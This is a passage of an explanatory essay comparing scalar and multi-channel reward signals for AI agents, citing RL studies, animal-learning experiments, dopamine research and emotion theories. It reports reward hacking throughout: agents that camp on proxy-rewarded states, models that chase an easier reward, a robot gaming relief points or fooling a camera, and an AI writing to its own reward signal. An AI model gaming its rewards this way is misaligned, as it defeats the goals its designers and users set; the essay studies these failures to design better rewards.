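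Adding diversity to the objective as a third dimension raises the final total from 14.1 to 17.3, but well-being still drops to zero. Splitting ad revenue into clicks and watch time would also add a dimension, but it would not protect diversity or well-being. Rewarding the minimum of the attributes in the objective would not protect the omitted ones either, because the system could still take resources from them to raise all the included ones slightly.

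Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as happens when each attribute brings diminishing benefits. The second is that an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. Under these conditions, any fixed objective that omits even one attribute eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, even if good feedback channels cover nine attributes out of ten.

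Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, though they admit this is hard when nobody has listed those attributes. Or people can keep changing the objective, each time choosing the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. Neither remedy makes the list of attributes longer. Combining the remedies works best. The objective then needs only two attributes at a time, the ones that are currently the most and least beneficial, for the robot to eventually reach the best state, which in the table means 5 for everything. Bodily needs shift an animal's priorities in a similar way, as food matters less after a meal. But in the model a person who knows the true values makes every change, and the robot has to move slowly enough for that person to keep up.

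### Rewards for means as well as ends

A channel can cover the right subject and still reward the wrong thing. Hunger rewards eating, which is only a means to survival and reproduction. Fear is also a proxy. The danger reading for the near-scald was 8, although nobody got hurt, because it measured predicted harm. The robot can therefore learn about scalds without causing any, but what it learns depends on someone's theory of what leads to harm.

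*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go. Its agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone, where each step has a reward of −1, and then move to the goal, which has a reward of 20 and sends it back to the common state. If each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 100, a full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step.

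Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for standing on the stepping stone, since it leads to the goal. The circuit earns 21 proxy points in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy never leaves it. The agent's true reward is −1 per step, the worst the environment allows. Marklund and colleagues proved that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this result once the goal is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

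They expect trouble wherever an agent can rarely return to the valuable states but can easily linger in promising ones. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed the ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung. Learned rewards are prone to this because people comparing two short clips tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position, and the standard training method treats being in that position as if it were itself rewarding.

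An affect-like signal could fail in the same way. If the robot earns relief points whenever danger falls, it can collect them by repeatedly swinging the tea towards a visitor and away again. The computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. Under it, the robot would lose as many points for each approach as it earns for the retreat, so it would gain nothing by going back and forth. A designer with a separate danger channel could apply this correction to danger alone, but so could one who combines the same readings into a single number.

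### Sum, minimum and veto on a checklist

Even when the channels cover everything and measure it correctly, the aggregation rule can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose a developer scores a chatbot's reply to somebody with chest pain on five items worth 0.2 each. The vital item is advice to call an ambulance, and the four easy ones are a greeting, headings, plain words and a length under 200 words. A reply with only the four easy items scores 0.8 under an ordinary sum. The veto in the table gives 0 if the vital item is missing and the ordinary sum otherwise.

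| Reply | Sum | Minimum | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cheap items, no ambulance | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambulance and one cheap item | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| All five items | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sum ranks the dangerous reply well above the useful one. The veto reverses the order, and the minimum gives both the same score.

Giving the ambulance item a heavier weight also reverses the order. If it is worth 0.5 and each easy item 0.125, the dangerous reply scores 0.5 and the useful one 0.625. But if the developer later adds two more easy items at 0.125 each, a reply with all six and no ambulance scores 0.75, again more than the useful one. Adding dimensions to a summed reward can therefore make it easier to game.

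Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, proved a version of this for two legitimate rewards, such as correctness and brevity. One habit might always produce short answers, of which 10% are correct. Another might produce correct answers 91% of the time, with 10% of all its answers both correct and short. Adding the two rewards gives the first habit an average of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 and the second 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01. Training on the sum therefore favours brevity because it is easier to achieve reliably. In their idealised model, the learner ends up with the short-answer habit wherever it starts. Whether that counts as hacking depends on what the designers want, since someone who valued brevity as much as correctness would not object.

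Li and colleagues propose a veto that gives 0 to an incorrect answer, ½ to a correct one and 1 to one that is both correct and short. The short-answer habit then averages 0.1 and the correct-answer habit about 0.51, and they proved that training under this veto selects correctness. Taking the minimum of the two rewards instead gives both habits 0.1, because each gives a correct and short answer 10% of the time.

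Giving brevity a smaller weight is less reliable than it looks because GRPO, a common method for training language models, rescales the rewards. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and on a hard prompt all eight answers are wrong but four are short. The short answers earn 0.1 and the long ones 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the adjusted scores are +1 and −1. A brevity weight of 0.001 would give exactly the same scores. Under the veto, all eight answers earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is better than learning to be brief and wrong. In experiments on one small model, lower weights delayed the point at which the easier reward came to dominate but did not prevent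 it.

The veto works only if the developer picks the right reward as the vital one. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes it least, because they expect shortcuts to cause large changes. They acknowledge this does not guarantee that the chosen reward matches the true goal. The method also assumes that exactly one reward deserves priority, which would be hard to defend for fear, pain and hunger.

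### The price of a minimum or a veto

Noise affects minimum and veto rules more than it affects a sum. Independent errors partly cancel when five readings are averaged, but a minimum takes only the lowest reading. If all five true values are equal and the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest reading is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the truth. With twenty channels, it is 1.87 below. An option with noisy readings therefore looks worse than an equally good one with steady readings. Adding veto channels also increases false alarms. If five channels each wrongly object 2% of the time, independently of one another, together they block about 10% of acceptable actions, and twenty would block about 33%.

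*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) reports a related problem in practice. Its algorithm keeps two copies of its predictions of future reward and uses the lower one, to correct a tendency to overestimate. Taking the lower prediction separately for each component of the reward made the estimates too low, and the agents performed worse. Using all the predictions from whichever copy had the lower total worked better.

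A learner can also become too cautious to learn anything. One of their simulated robots had to walk on two legs over obstacles and lost points for falling. Early in training it fell much more often than it moved forward, so it learned to stand still. When the researchers cut the weight on falling to 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the robot made more progress early on. That reward was an ordinary sum, and a veto on falling would probably have made the problem worse. Using the minimum score as the reward also gives beginners little to learn from. On the five-item checklist, a chatbot that satisfies one item and later four earns 0 both times, so the reward doesn't reflect its improvement.

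Finally, one broken channel can override the others under a minimum or a veto. If a faulty sensor reports the worst possible contamination for every trip, a sum falls by the same amount for each option, so the ranking stays the same. Under a minimum, all the options tie, and if contamination carries a veto, the robot stays in the kitchen. A sensor stuck at "clean" disables the veto. A veto also makes one sensor, such as the ceiling camera with the blind corner, especially worth fooling for a robot that is looking for loopholes.

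For most preferences, like hotter tea or a shorter route, adding the rewards together is sensible because people accept trade-offs between them. A veto suits a few requirements that are vital and easy to measure reliably. Emotional signals don't fit this description well, because fear is often vital but also often mistaken.

### A separate prediction for each reward

Designers can also keep the summed reward but have the agent predict each component separately. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed that an agent learn one value function for each component of its reward and add up the predictions whenever it has to choose. Byrnes points out that the total is the same as with a single value function, so the agent makes the same choices. Because both designs use the same information, this is a clean comparison,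 and neither does better on behaviour alone.

The gains he claims are for the robot's overseers. Suppose the robot predicts that carrying tea will bring 5 points for the task and 1 for praise, and that hovering beside the owner will bring 0 for the task and 7 for praise. The totals are 6 and 7, so it hovers. An overseer who sees only the totals can't tell why. With the separate predictions, the overseer can see that praise is the cause and leave it out of the sum. The plans are then worth 5 and 0, so the robot carries the tea.

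Byrnes imagines an alien deleting a person's desire for admiration to show how slowly an agent that had learned to predict only total reward would adjust. The person would stop telling jokes after a few unrewarding evenings, but if they had become a football fan to fit in with friends, they might keep watching for months. He argues that people who discover a mistake in a powerful AI's reward should not have to wait for its old habits to fade. A commenter replied that an agent that plans ahead with a model of the world would adjust at once anyway. Byrnes only partly agreed, and he has since come to think that the brain keeps separate predictions rather than only a total.

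He guessed that the extra predictions would add only a few percent to the computation. MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI built something very close to his design and tested it on eight simulated control tasks. The simplest version did clearly worse than the ordinary learner. After they corrected the pessimism and reduced conflicts between the components during training, their agent slightly outperformed the ordinary learner overall, though its results varied more.

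MacGlashan and colleagues also show that the separate predictions are easy to misread. A component can contribute a lot of value without affecting the choice. If the robot expects 20 points for staying charged whichever route it takes, those points make up most of the total but don't affect which route it picks. They therefore measure a component's influence, meaning how much the agent's action would change without it. The predictions can also be wrong. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the agent sometimes predicted positive points for crashing, although the game only deducts points for it.

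A more basic objection is that dropping a component leaves the remaining predictions unchanged, and those are based on how the agent behaves now. A robot that has always rushed to earn praise predicts spills on the assumption that it will keep rushing. Removing praise changes its next choice, but that choice still relies on the old predictions. As MacGlashan and colleagues warn, changing the weights does not show what the agent would do after retraining.

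Byrnes accepts that the policy, the part of the agent that suggests actions, also stays the same at first. The robot would still think of hovering, and might do it out of habit, but would find the idea unappealing whenever it stopped to evaluate it. He thinks this is enough for safety, because dangerous behaviour would involve new and clever plans, which the agent would have to evaluate. That seems plausible for an agent that weighs its options before acting, but good alternatives may never come up if the old reward trained the robot not to think of them. The argument does not help with a language model that simply produces text from its policy. If that model was trained with GRPO, there would be no separate predictions to edit, because GRPO does not train a value function.

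Commenters on Byrnes's post pointed out that a method called successor features already did much of this. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for each step as a list of features φ multiplied by a list of weights w. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w,

where ψ holds the predicted discounted total of each feature. When the weights change, one multiplication gives the new value. Their example is an animal that values food and water differently depending on whether it is hungry or thirsty.

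They also partly answer the objection about the unchanged policy by storing several policies. Suppose the robot has learned one policy for a hurried owner and another for a cautious one. When a new owner arrives with different weights, the robot calculates the value of each stored policy under those weights and, at every step, takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues proved that if the predictions are accurate, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored one.

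They also put a limit on how far it can fall short of the best policy for the new weights. With accurate predictions, the loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (size of the largest feature list) × (distance from w to the nearest weights already trained on).

With γ = 0.9, features of size at most 1 and a distance of 0.1, the loss is at most 20 × 0.1 = 2, compared with a perfect return of about 10 for weights of length 1. The guarantee weakens steadily as the new owner's priorities move away from familiar ones. In one experiment, an agent collected objects in four connected rooms while the value of each type of object kept changing. Over 250 tasks, its average reward was more than twice that of another method that also reused old policies. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 target positions also improved at reaching 8 others it had never practised.

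This is a limited kind of value generalisation, because the features and the way the environment works have to stay the same while the priorities change. A robot with features for speed and spills can immediately give spills more weight when its owner buys a white carpet. But if a toddler starts crawling under the tray, the robot has no prediction about toddlers to give more weight to.

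## How animals and people learn from several kinds of feedback

Animals receive nausea, pain, hunger and thirst as separate signals, which is the kind of feedback the tea robot's owner would like to give. Experiments have tested what animals learn from these signals and how their brains combine them to make one choice.

### Nausea, shock and their likely causes

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) let rats drink saccharin-flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. They then made some rats sick, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been made sick had mainly learned to avoid the taste, while those that had been shocked had mainly learned to avoid the light and noise.

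Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, explains that the preference would not have reversed if tastes were simply easier to learn about or if sickness were worse than a shock. But the experiment had no control groups. Sickness might make a rat wary of any new taste for a while, and a shock might make it jumpy about lights and noises, even if the rat had learned nothing about what caused the sickness or shock.

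Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects are real but brief. Rats were wary of a new taste 35 minutes after a lithium injection, but not six hours after. To rule these effects out, they used six groups of rats and a single learning trial. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, then got lithium, a shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the shocked rats got lithium and the rats that had been given lithium got a shock, so that all of them had experienced both. In a test four days later, rats almost completely avoided a light that had come before a shock and a taste that had come before sickness. They showed no sign of having learned to link the light with sickness or the taste with a shock.

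Rats can also connect a taste with sickness that begins four to six hours later, a delay that researchers have not found in other kinds of learning. They therefore link each kind of feedback to a different probable cause, nausea to something swallowed in the last few hours and pain to something just seen or heard. A rat that received only a scalar reward of −8 in both cases would have to consider every taste, sight and sound from the past several hours.

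This is good evidence for telling a learner what kind of harm has occurred. It is weaker evidence for separate rewards, because a learner with a scalar reward could observe the kind of harm and have the same assumptions about causes. Those assumptions can be wrong. In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein reported that children who ate an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy tended to refuse it later, although the drugs had made them sick.

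### A hated lever becomes attractive

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever was always followed by a squirt of salt solution, three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Another was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

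The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, and their interest in the other two levers did not change. When their salt levels had recovered, they lost interest in the salt lever.

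A Q-learner that had stored a single value for the lever could not do this. The value would stay negative until the learner tasted salt in the new state and found it pleasant. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt and recalculated the lever's value from their current need. Even an ordinary planner would have struggled, because it would look up how good salt had been in the past, and these rats had only ever found it unpleasant.

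Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model that adds the logarithm of a bodily factor, κ, to the learned value. When the body is in its usual state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a lever worth −2 stays at −2. If lack of salt raises κ to 55, whose natural logarithm is about 4, the lever is worth about 2. Multiplying the learned value by a positive factor could not change its sign. But κ has to apply only to salt, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive too.

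*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights it by the current need for that type. Successor features and Byrnes's separate value predictions use the same arithmetic. If the salt lever predicts one unit of salt and the weight on salt goes from −3 to +3, the lever's value also goes from −3 to +3, without any new trials.

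The result is a case of value generalisation, since the rats behaved sensibly in a state they had never experienced. But wild rats often run short of salt, so evolution had already set how much salt should matter to a rat that lacks it. A robot with separate predictions would also need somebody to tell it how much each one matters in a situation that nobody has met before. The designer of a household robot can't rely on evolution to have settled how much each prediction should matter around crawling toddlers.

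The flexibility has other limits. In earlier experiments, rats that needed salt and had to remember which action used to produce it did not work for it until they had tasted it again. The rats that chewed the lever gained nothing by it, since the lever was not salty and pressing it had never produced salt. An attraction to signs of salt helps animals in the wild, as when elephants in Kenya follow volcanic smoke to salt-bearing rocks. But it led the caged rats to treat a sign of the reward as if it were the reward, much as Marklund and colleagues' agent stayed on its stepping stone.

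### One dopamine signal or several

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons release when something turns out better than expected. In the standard theory, these neurons broadcast the gap between predicted and actual reward, which is the bracketed term in the Q-learning equation. The brain would then learn from a single number, even though the body has many needs.

Bodily needs affect the dopamine signal. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt normally pushes rats' dopamine activity below its resting level, but in salt-depleted rats it produces larger peaks than sugar does. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that once rats had eaten their fill, a food cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, without any relearning. Both results are compatible with a scalar reward.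 *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models the salt responses with an ordinary learner whose single reward depends on the state of its body.

Differences between neurons are a more serious challenge. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey, which saw pictures that predicted various amounts of juice or banana. All 19 responded more when the predicted reward was more valuable, but in 7 the response also depended on whether it was juice or banana. If every neuron carried the same signal, those that responded strongly to the largest juice reward should also have responded strongly to the largest piece of banana, but the correlation was close to zero. One neuron fired more slowly for the largest piece of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. Most neurons carried a mixture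 of the two signals, so the data do not support a dedicated set of neurons for each reward. Millidge and colleagues describe their test as preliminary, which is fair for so few neurons from one animal.

A larger experiment with mice had somewhat different results. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 dopamine neurons responded to both tones, and in thirsty mice 62% of 69 did. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. But when the mice were hungry, the average response to the food tone was nearly three times the response to the water tone, and when they were thirsty, the response to the water tone was larger. Mamaligas and colleagues think the adjustment for need probably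 happens before the signals reach the dopamine neurons. If so, the brain handles food and water separately at an early stage, then sends the adjusted signals through largely the same dopamine neurons.

Dopamine neurons also respond to things other than value. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus* describes responses in rats and people when an equally valuable reward replaces the one they expected. These responses could help an animal learn what a cue leads to, which is what the salt-deprived rats needed to know. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports dopamine signals tied to particular visual features, and links them to a theory in which each neuron computes its prediction error from a different subset of features. The reward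 in such a theory can still be one number, which the neurons predict from different features, although people sometimes describe this as a vector of rewards.

The best evidence for separate channels concerns threats. *System-wide dissociation of reward and aversive dopaminergic signals* measured dopamine at many sites in mouse brains. Reward signals were widespread, but responses to unpleasant events differed by region. In *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local evaluation*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) had thirsty mice fetch water near a "monster" object. The striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions, receives dopamine in several places. Dopamine at its tail tracked the monster's distance and position relative to the mouse. Dopamine in its lower front part tracked how fast the mouse was approaching its current goal, either water or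 shelter.

The jobs of these apparent fear and goal channels overlap. Destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the front part made mice worse at both getting water and avoiding the monster. A designer who copied this arrangement would include a quick alarm for visible threats and a general system that treats reaching safety as another goal.

The single-signal theory still explains a great deal. *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement in Rats* found similar patterns of dopamine activity when rats pressed levers for tasty food and for the company of another rat. Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, told The Transmitter that the theory's power to predict what neurons do is "amazing".

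### A common currency

Even if an animal learns from several kinds of feedback, when it is both hungry and thirsty it has to choose whether to seek food or water first. Many neuroscientists think the brain makes such choices by converting every option into a common currency of value. Sripada (2026) reviews the evidence in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition*. Activity in the lower front part of the striatum and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobes) rises with the value of food, money, attractive faces and social gains, and it predicts how people trade one for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* argues against a common currency, but one of the experiments it covers found that activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the rate at which people traded money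 for looking at attractive faces.

How much an animal values one reward relative to another depends on what it needs. In the experiment by Mamaligas and colleagues, hungry mice earned the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials, while thirsty mice did so on 28% and 70%. Morten Kringelbach and colleagues reported a similar effect in people in 2003. After people drank their fill of either tomato juice or chocolate milk, part of the orbitofrontal cortex responded less to that drink but not to the other one.

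Sripada also gives a "How else?" argument for a shared scale. Without one, the brain would have to store a separate trade-off for each pair of goods and revise many of them whenever one good changed. Ten goods make 45 pairs, even before counting different amounts of each.

Critics reply that people mostly choose by rules of thumb, that irrelevant options change their preferences, and that some learning algorithms never calculate the value of an option. For example, a player of rock, paper, scissors can learn to pick each move a third of the time without storing a value for any move. Sripada answers that total reward still guided the learning, so the common currency operated during training even if the player no longer uses it. This is true of those algorithms and of a language model trained with GRPO. But it widens the claim considerably and makes it hard to find evidence against, because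 the currency can operate during learning, during choice or in a contest between mental systems. Sripada nevertheless insists that the theory could turn out false in particular areas.

*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* argues that the brain puts different rewards on a common scale but does not convert them into a common currency. In a brain-imaging study, a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced activity in the same range, which would make them comparable. But the brain also has to keep track of which reward it is pursuing, because an animal cannot work out from a value alone whether to drink something or stand near it for warmth.

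This position best fits the findings on the salt lever and the hungry mice. Animals seem to remember different kinds of reward separately and compare them when they choose, giving each a weight that depends on need. This supports designing machines that predict each kind of reward separately and vary the weights. It gives little support to the stronger claim that a single number cannot guide the choice itself.

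### Emotions, bodies and needs

In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that mammals inherit seven separate emotional systems, for seeking, fear, rage, lust, care, play and panic at separation. A machine based on this theory would have seven channels of feedback. His main evidence was that electrically stimulating particular sites deep in the brain makes animals attack, flee or explore in an organised way, and that animals will work to switch some kinds of stimulation on and others off.

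The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett disagrees, arguing in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) that the brain constructs each episode of fear or anger from bodily sensations, the situation and concepts learned from other people. She accepts that animals have circuits for freezing and fleeing but does not equate them with fear, since a frightened person may do neither. A designer who followed Barrett would build in a few bodily signals and let the machine learn its own emotional categories. In a new situation, this machine would rely on the categories it had learned, while one based on Panksepp's theory would have ready-made responses.

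Antonio Damasio theorised that feelings guide decisions. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a patient he called Elliot, who still did well on intelligence tests after surgery for a brain tumour but made disastrous decisions about work, money and marriage. The tumour had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Damasio proposed that bodily reactions, which he called somatic markers, normally tag options as good or bad before a person has finished reasoning about them, and that Elliot had lost these tags.

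His colleague Antoine Bechara tested the idea with four decks of cards. In two decks, each card paid $100, but every ten cards brought average losses of $1,250, a net loss of $250. In the other two, each card paid $50 and every ten cards brought losses of $250, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the lower-paying decks, and their palms began to sweat before they reached for a bad deck. Patients with damage like Elliot's kept choosing the bad decks and did not sweat beforehand.

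Later work weakened this interpretation. The bad decks start with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that losses came early, patients did about as well as healthy people. Tiago Maia and James McClelland found in 2004 that healthy players who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so they may not have needed a bodily hunch. Even if Damasio is right, a tag that marks an option as good or bad is close to a learned scalar value. The patients show that damage to valuation impairs decisions, but not that valuation needs several dimensions.

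In *The Hidden Spring* (2021), the neuropsychologist Mark Solms argues that an organism cannot treat its needs as a single total to be reduced, because it has to meet each of them. Extra sleep does not make up for a lack of water. Solms thinks needs feel different so that the brain can keep them apart and decide which is most urgent.

This is a strong argument against a fixed weighted sum, which would let sleep compensate for thirst, but it does not rule out other ways of producing a single number. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) combine all of an agent's needs into one drive, the distance between its body's current state and its ideal state, and reward the agent for reducing that distance. With a suitable formula, severe thirst counts for much more than several mild discomforts. The minimum rule would also prevent sleep from compensating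 for dehydration.

### How people get round their own feelings

Human behaviour suggests that separate feedback channels do not make a learner hard to game. People have fear, pain, hunger, disgust and affection, and they still drink diet cola, take heroin and use contraception. Sweetness is a proxy for calories and sexual pleasure for reproduction, but people have found ways to get these signals without the results that led evolution to favour them.

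Drugs show how badly one feedback channel can distort the others. A person with a severe addiction may go hungry and lose friends even though the separate signals for hunger and loneliness still work. Robinson and Berridge found that rats could want a taste that had only ever disgusted them. They argue that a drug can increase wanting far beyond any pleasure a person has had from it, perhaps even when the person knows the experience will be unpleasant.

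A feedback channel specific to one need can also give whoever tampers with it precise control. Mamaligas and colleagues used a drug to switch on hunger neurons in five well-fed mice, which then completed 65% of food trials instead of 22%. Their dopamine neurons' response to the food tone was more than 50% larger than in mice that really needed food, while the response to the water tone stayed the same. An AI system that could write to its own hunger signal would have equally precise control over its responses.

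A separate feedback channel can sometimes detect a false reward that another channel misses. In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues tested mice that could not taste sweetness. The mice still learned to prefer sugar water to plain water, but did not learn to prefer artificially sweetened water, which suggests that their bodies detected the calories after they drank. Mamaligas and colleagues cite work showing that food and water activate largely different dopamine neurons once swallowed, even though cues for them activate mostly the same ones. A sweetener can therefore taste like sugar without producing the signal that sugar produces after it is swallowed. This second signal helps because it measures the goal later and in a different way than taste does, whereas a second taste receptor would respond to the sweetener just as the first does.

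Evolved drives also generalise poorly to some new environments, because the drives stay the same when the environment changes. A taste for sugar and fat served people well when both were scarce, but it does harm now that both are plentiful. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that birds would abandon their own eggs to sit on much larger artificial ones.

Affect-like feedback will not necessarily fail in machines. Engineers can test a machine in advance and change its rewards, whereas evolution could not prepare drives for supermarkets and cannot repair them within a lifetime. People who use contraception also do not regard it as a mistake, since reproduction was never their own goal. But the human record is still discouraging for designers, who shape a machine's drives as evolution shaped human drives and want the original purpose to survive.

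### What designers would copy

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people value, because it also depends on their beliefs. A racing heart, for example, can mean attraction or exercise. Sennesh and Ramstead want AI systems to model how bodily states produce human feelings, and suggest starting with *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that moves towards some chemicals and away from others. The worm's needs determine how much each chemical matters, but the reward in their model is a single number, the rate at which conditions improve as the worm moves. They have not yet trained an AI system this way.

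In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of essays from 2022, Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies inborn drives. He hopes to work out which of these drives produce compassion and the wish for other people's approval, then write something similar into an AI's reward function. The obstacle is that the inborn circuits have no built-in way to identify which learned thoughts are about somebody else's suffering. He suspects that thinking about another person's pain briefly sets off one's own involuntary reactions, and that the inborn circuits can detect these.

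Human social drives also include envy, spite and a desire for status. Byrnes would leave those out, but it is unclear whether compassion would work the same way without them, or in a machine that did not grow up among people. Even among humans, some people have little compassion despite a normal upbringing. His proposal at least identifies something neuroscientists could look for.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun proposed an agent with unchangeable, built-in costs for things like pain and hunger, and perhaps a reward for seeing joy in nearby humans. A separate, trainable module would predict future costs. The design sums the built-in costs using adjustable weights, so the final signal is a scalar. Byrnes replied in 2023 that nobody knows how to write costs that would make such an agent kind. For example, the agent would need a learned detector to recognise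 joy, and a fixed reward based on the detector's output would also reward forced smiles.

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that AI systems should have something like maternal instincts. He argued that a baby and its mother are the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, but admitted he did not know how to build these instincts into AI. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own, and said the two drives he would build in were submission to humans and empathy.

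The example is weaker than it sounds, because a crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but she still decides what it eats, where it sleeps and what it may play with. Caring about someone is different from accepting correction from them, and people would want a powerful AI to do both. Parental instincts can also be exploited. Reed warblers, for example, exhaust themselves feeding a cuckoo chick several times their size.

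These proposals differ mainly in what they would reward. Designers could use a single number to reward compassion, and giving a machine seven emotional channels would not guarantee compassion.

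## Trained agents with fear, pain or disgust signals

The ideas of Byrnes, LeCun and Hinton are still proposals, but several groups have trained agents with simpler signals for fear and pain. Most of these agents play games, steer robots or drive simulated cars, tasks in which researchers can count accidents.

### A lasting memory of danger

A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to predict the value of each action, and it trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, disasters become rare in the buffer, and the network slowly forgets that they are bad. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember to avoid them.

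Their remedy, which they first released in 2016, adds a second network, F, that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It works as follows:

1. The designers say which events count as catastrophes, such as losing a life in a game.
2. After each catastrophe, the agent copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius.
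3. After every turn, F trains on a batch drawn half from each buffer, learning to output 1 for danger and 0 for safety.
4. The Q-network trains towards a lower target, r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′), where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty.

With λ = 40 and a 30% chance of catastrophe, the agent loses 12 points for entering a state even if nothing bad follows. Catastrophes are rare enough for the danger buffer to keep every example, so F still detects danger long after the last one.

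A penalty for being near a catastrophe could make the agent too timid. Lipton and colleagues limit how much reward this can lose, assuming that F is accurate, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the best policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time. The penalty then lowers that policy's average score by at most λε per step. The policy the agent prefers under the penalty must score at least as well, so its actual average reward is at most λε below the best possible. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, that is 0.005 per step. With λ = 40 and the same ε it is 0.4, and once ε reaches 2.5% the limit covers the whole reward range and guarantees nothing. The guarantee would be of little use for the tea robot, because carrying hot drinks close to people would often put even its best policy in danger.

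Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to demonstrate the forgetting. The player stands on a hill and earns more reward the higher they stand, but falls off if they go too far. An ordinary DQN quickly learned to stay near the top, but later began always moving uphill and kept falling off. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a fear radius of 5 worked on some runs and failed on others. On the bad runs, F gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. On the good runs, it often gave probabilities between 10% and 50%, which probably gave the agent more information about how close it was to failure. After the researchers widened the radius to 20, the fearful agents did far better than the ordinary ones.

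Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the fearful agent scored more points and lost fewer lives than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the fearful agent learned to cross. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the fearful agent scored much higher but died about as often. They suspect that it found a way of playing that gives up lives to score points. This is possible because the agent subtracts fear from an ordinary scalar target, so enough points can outweigh it.

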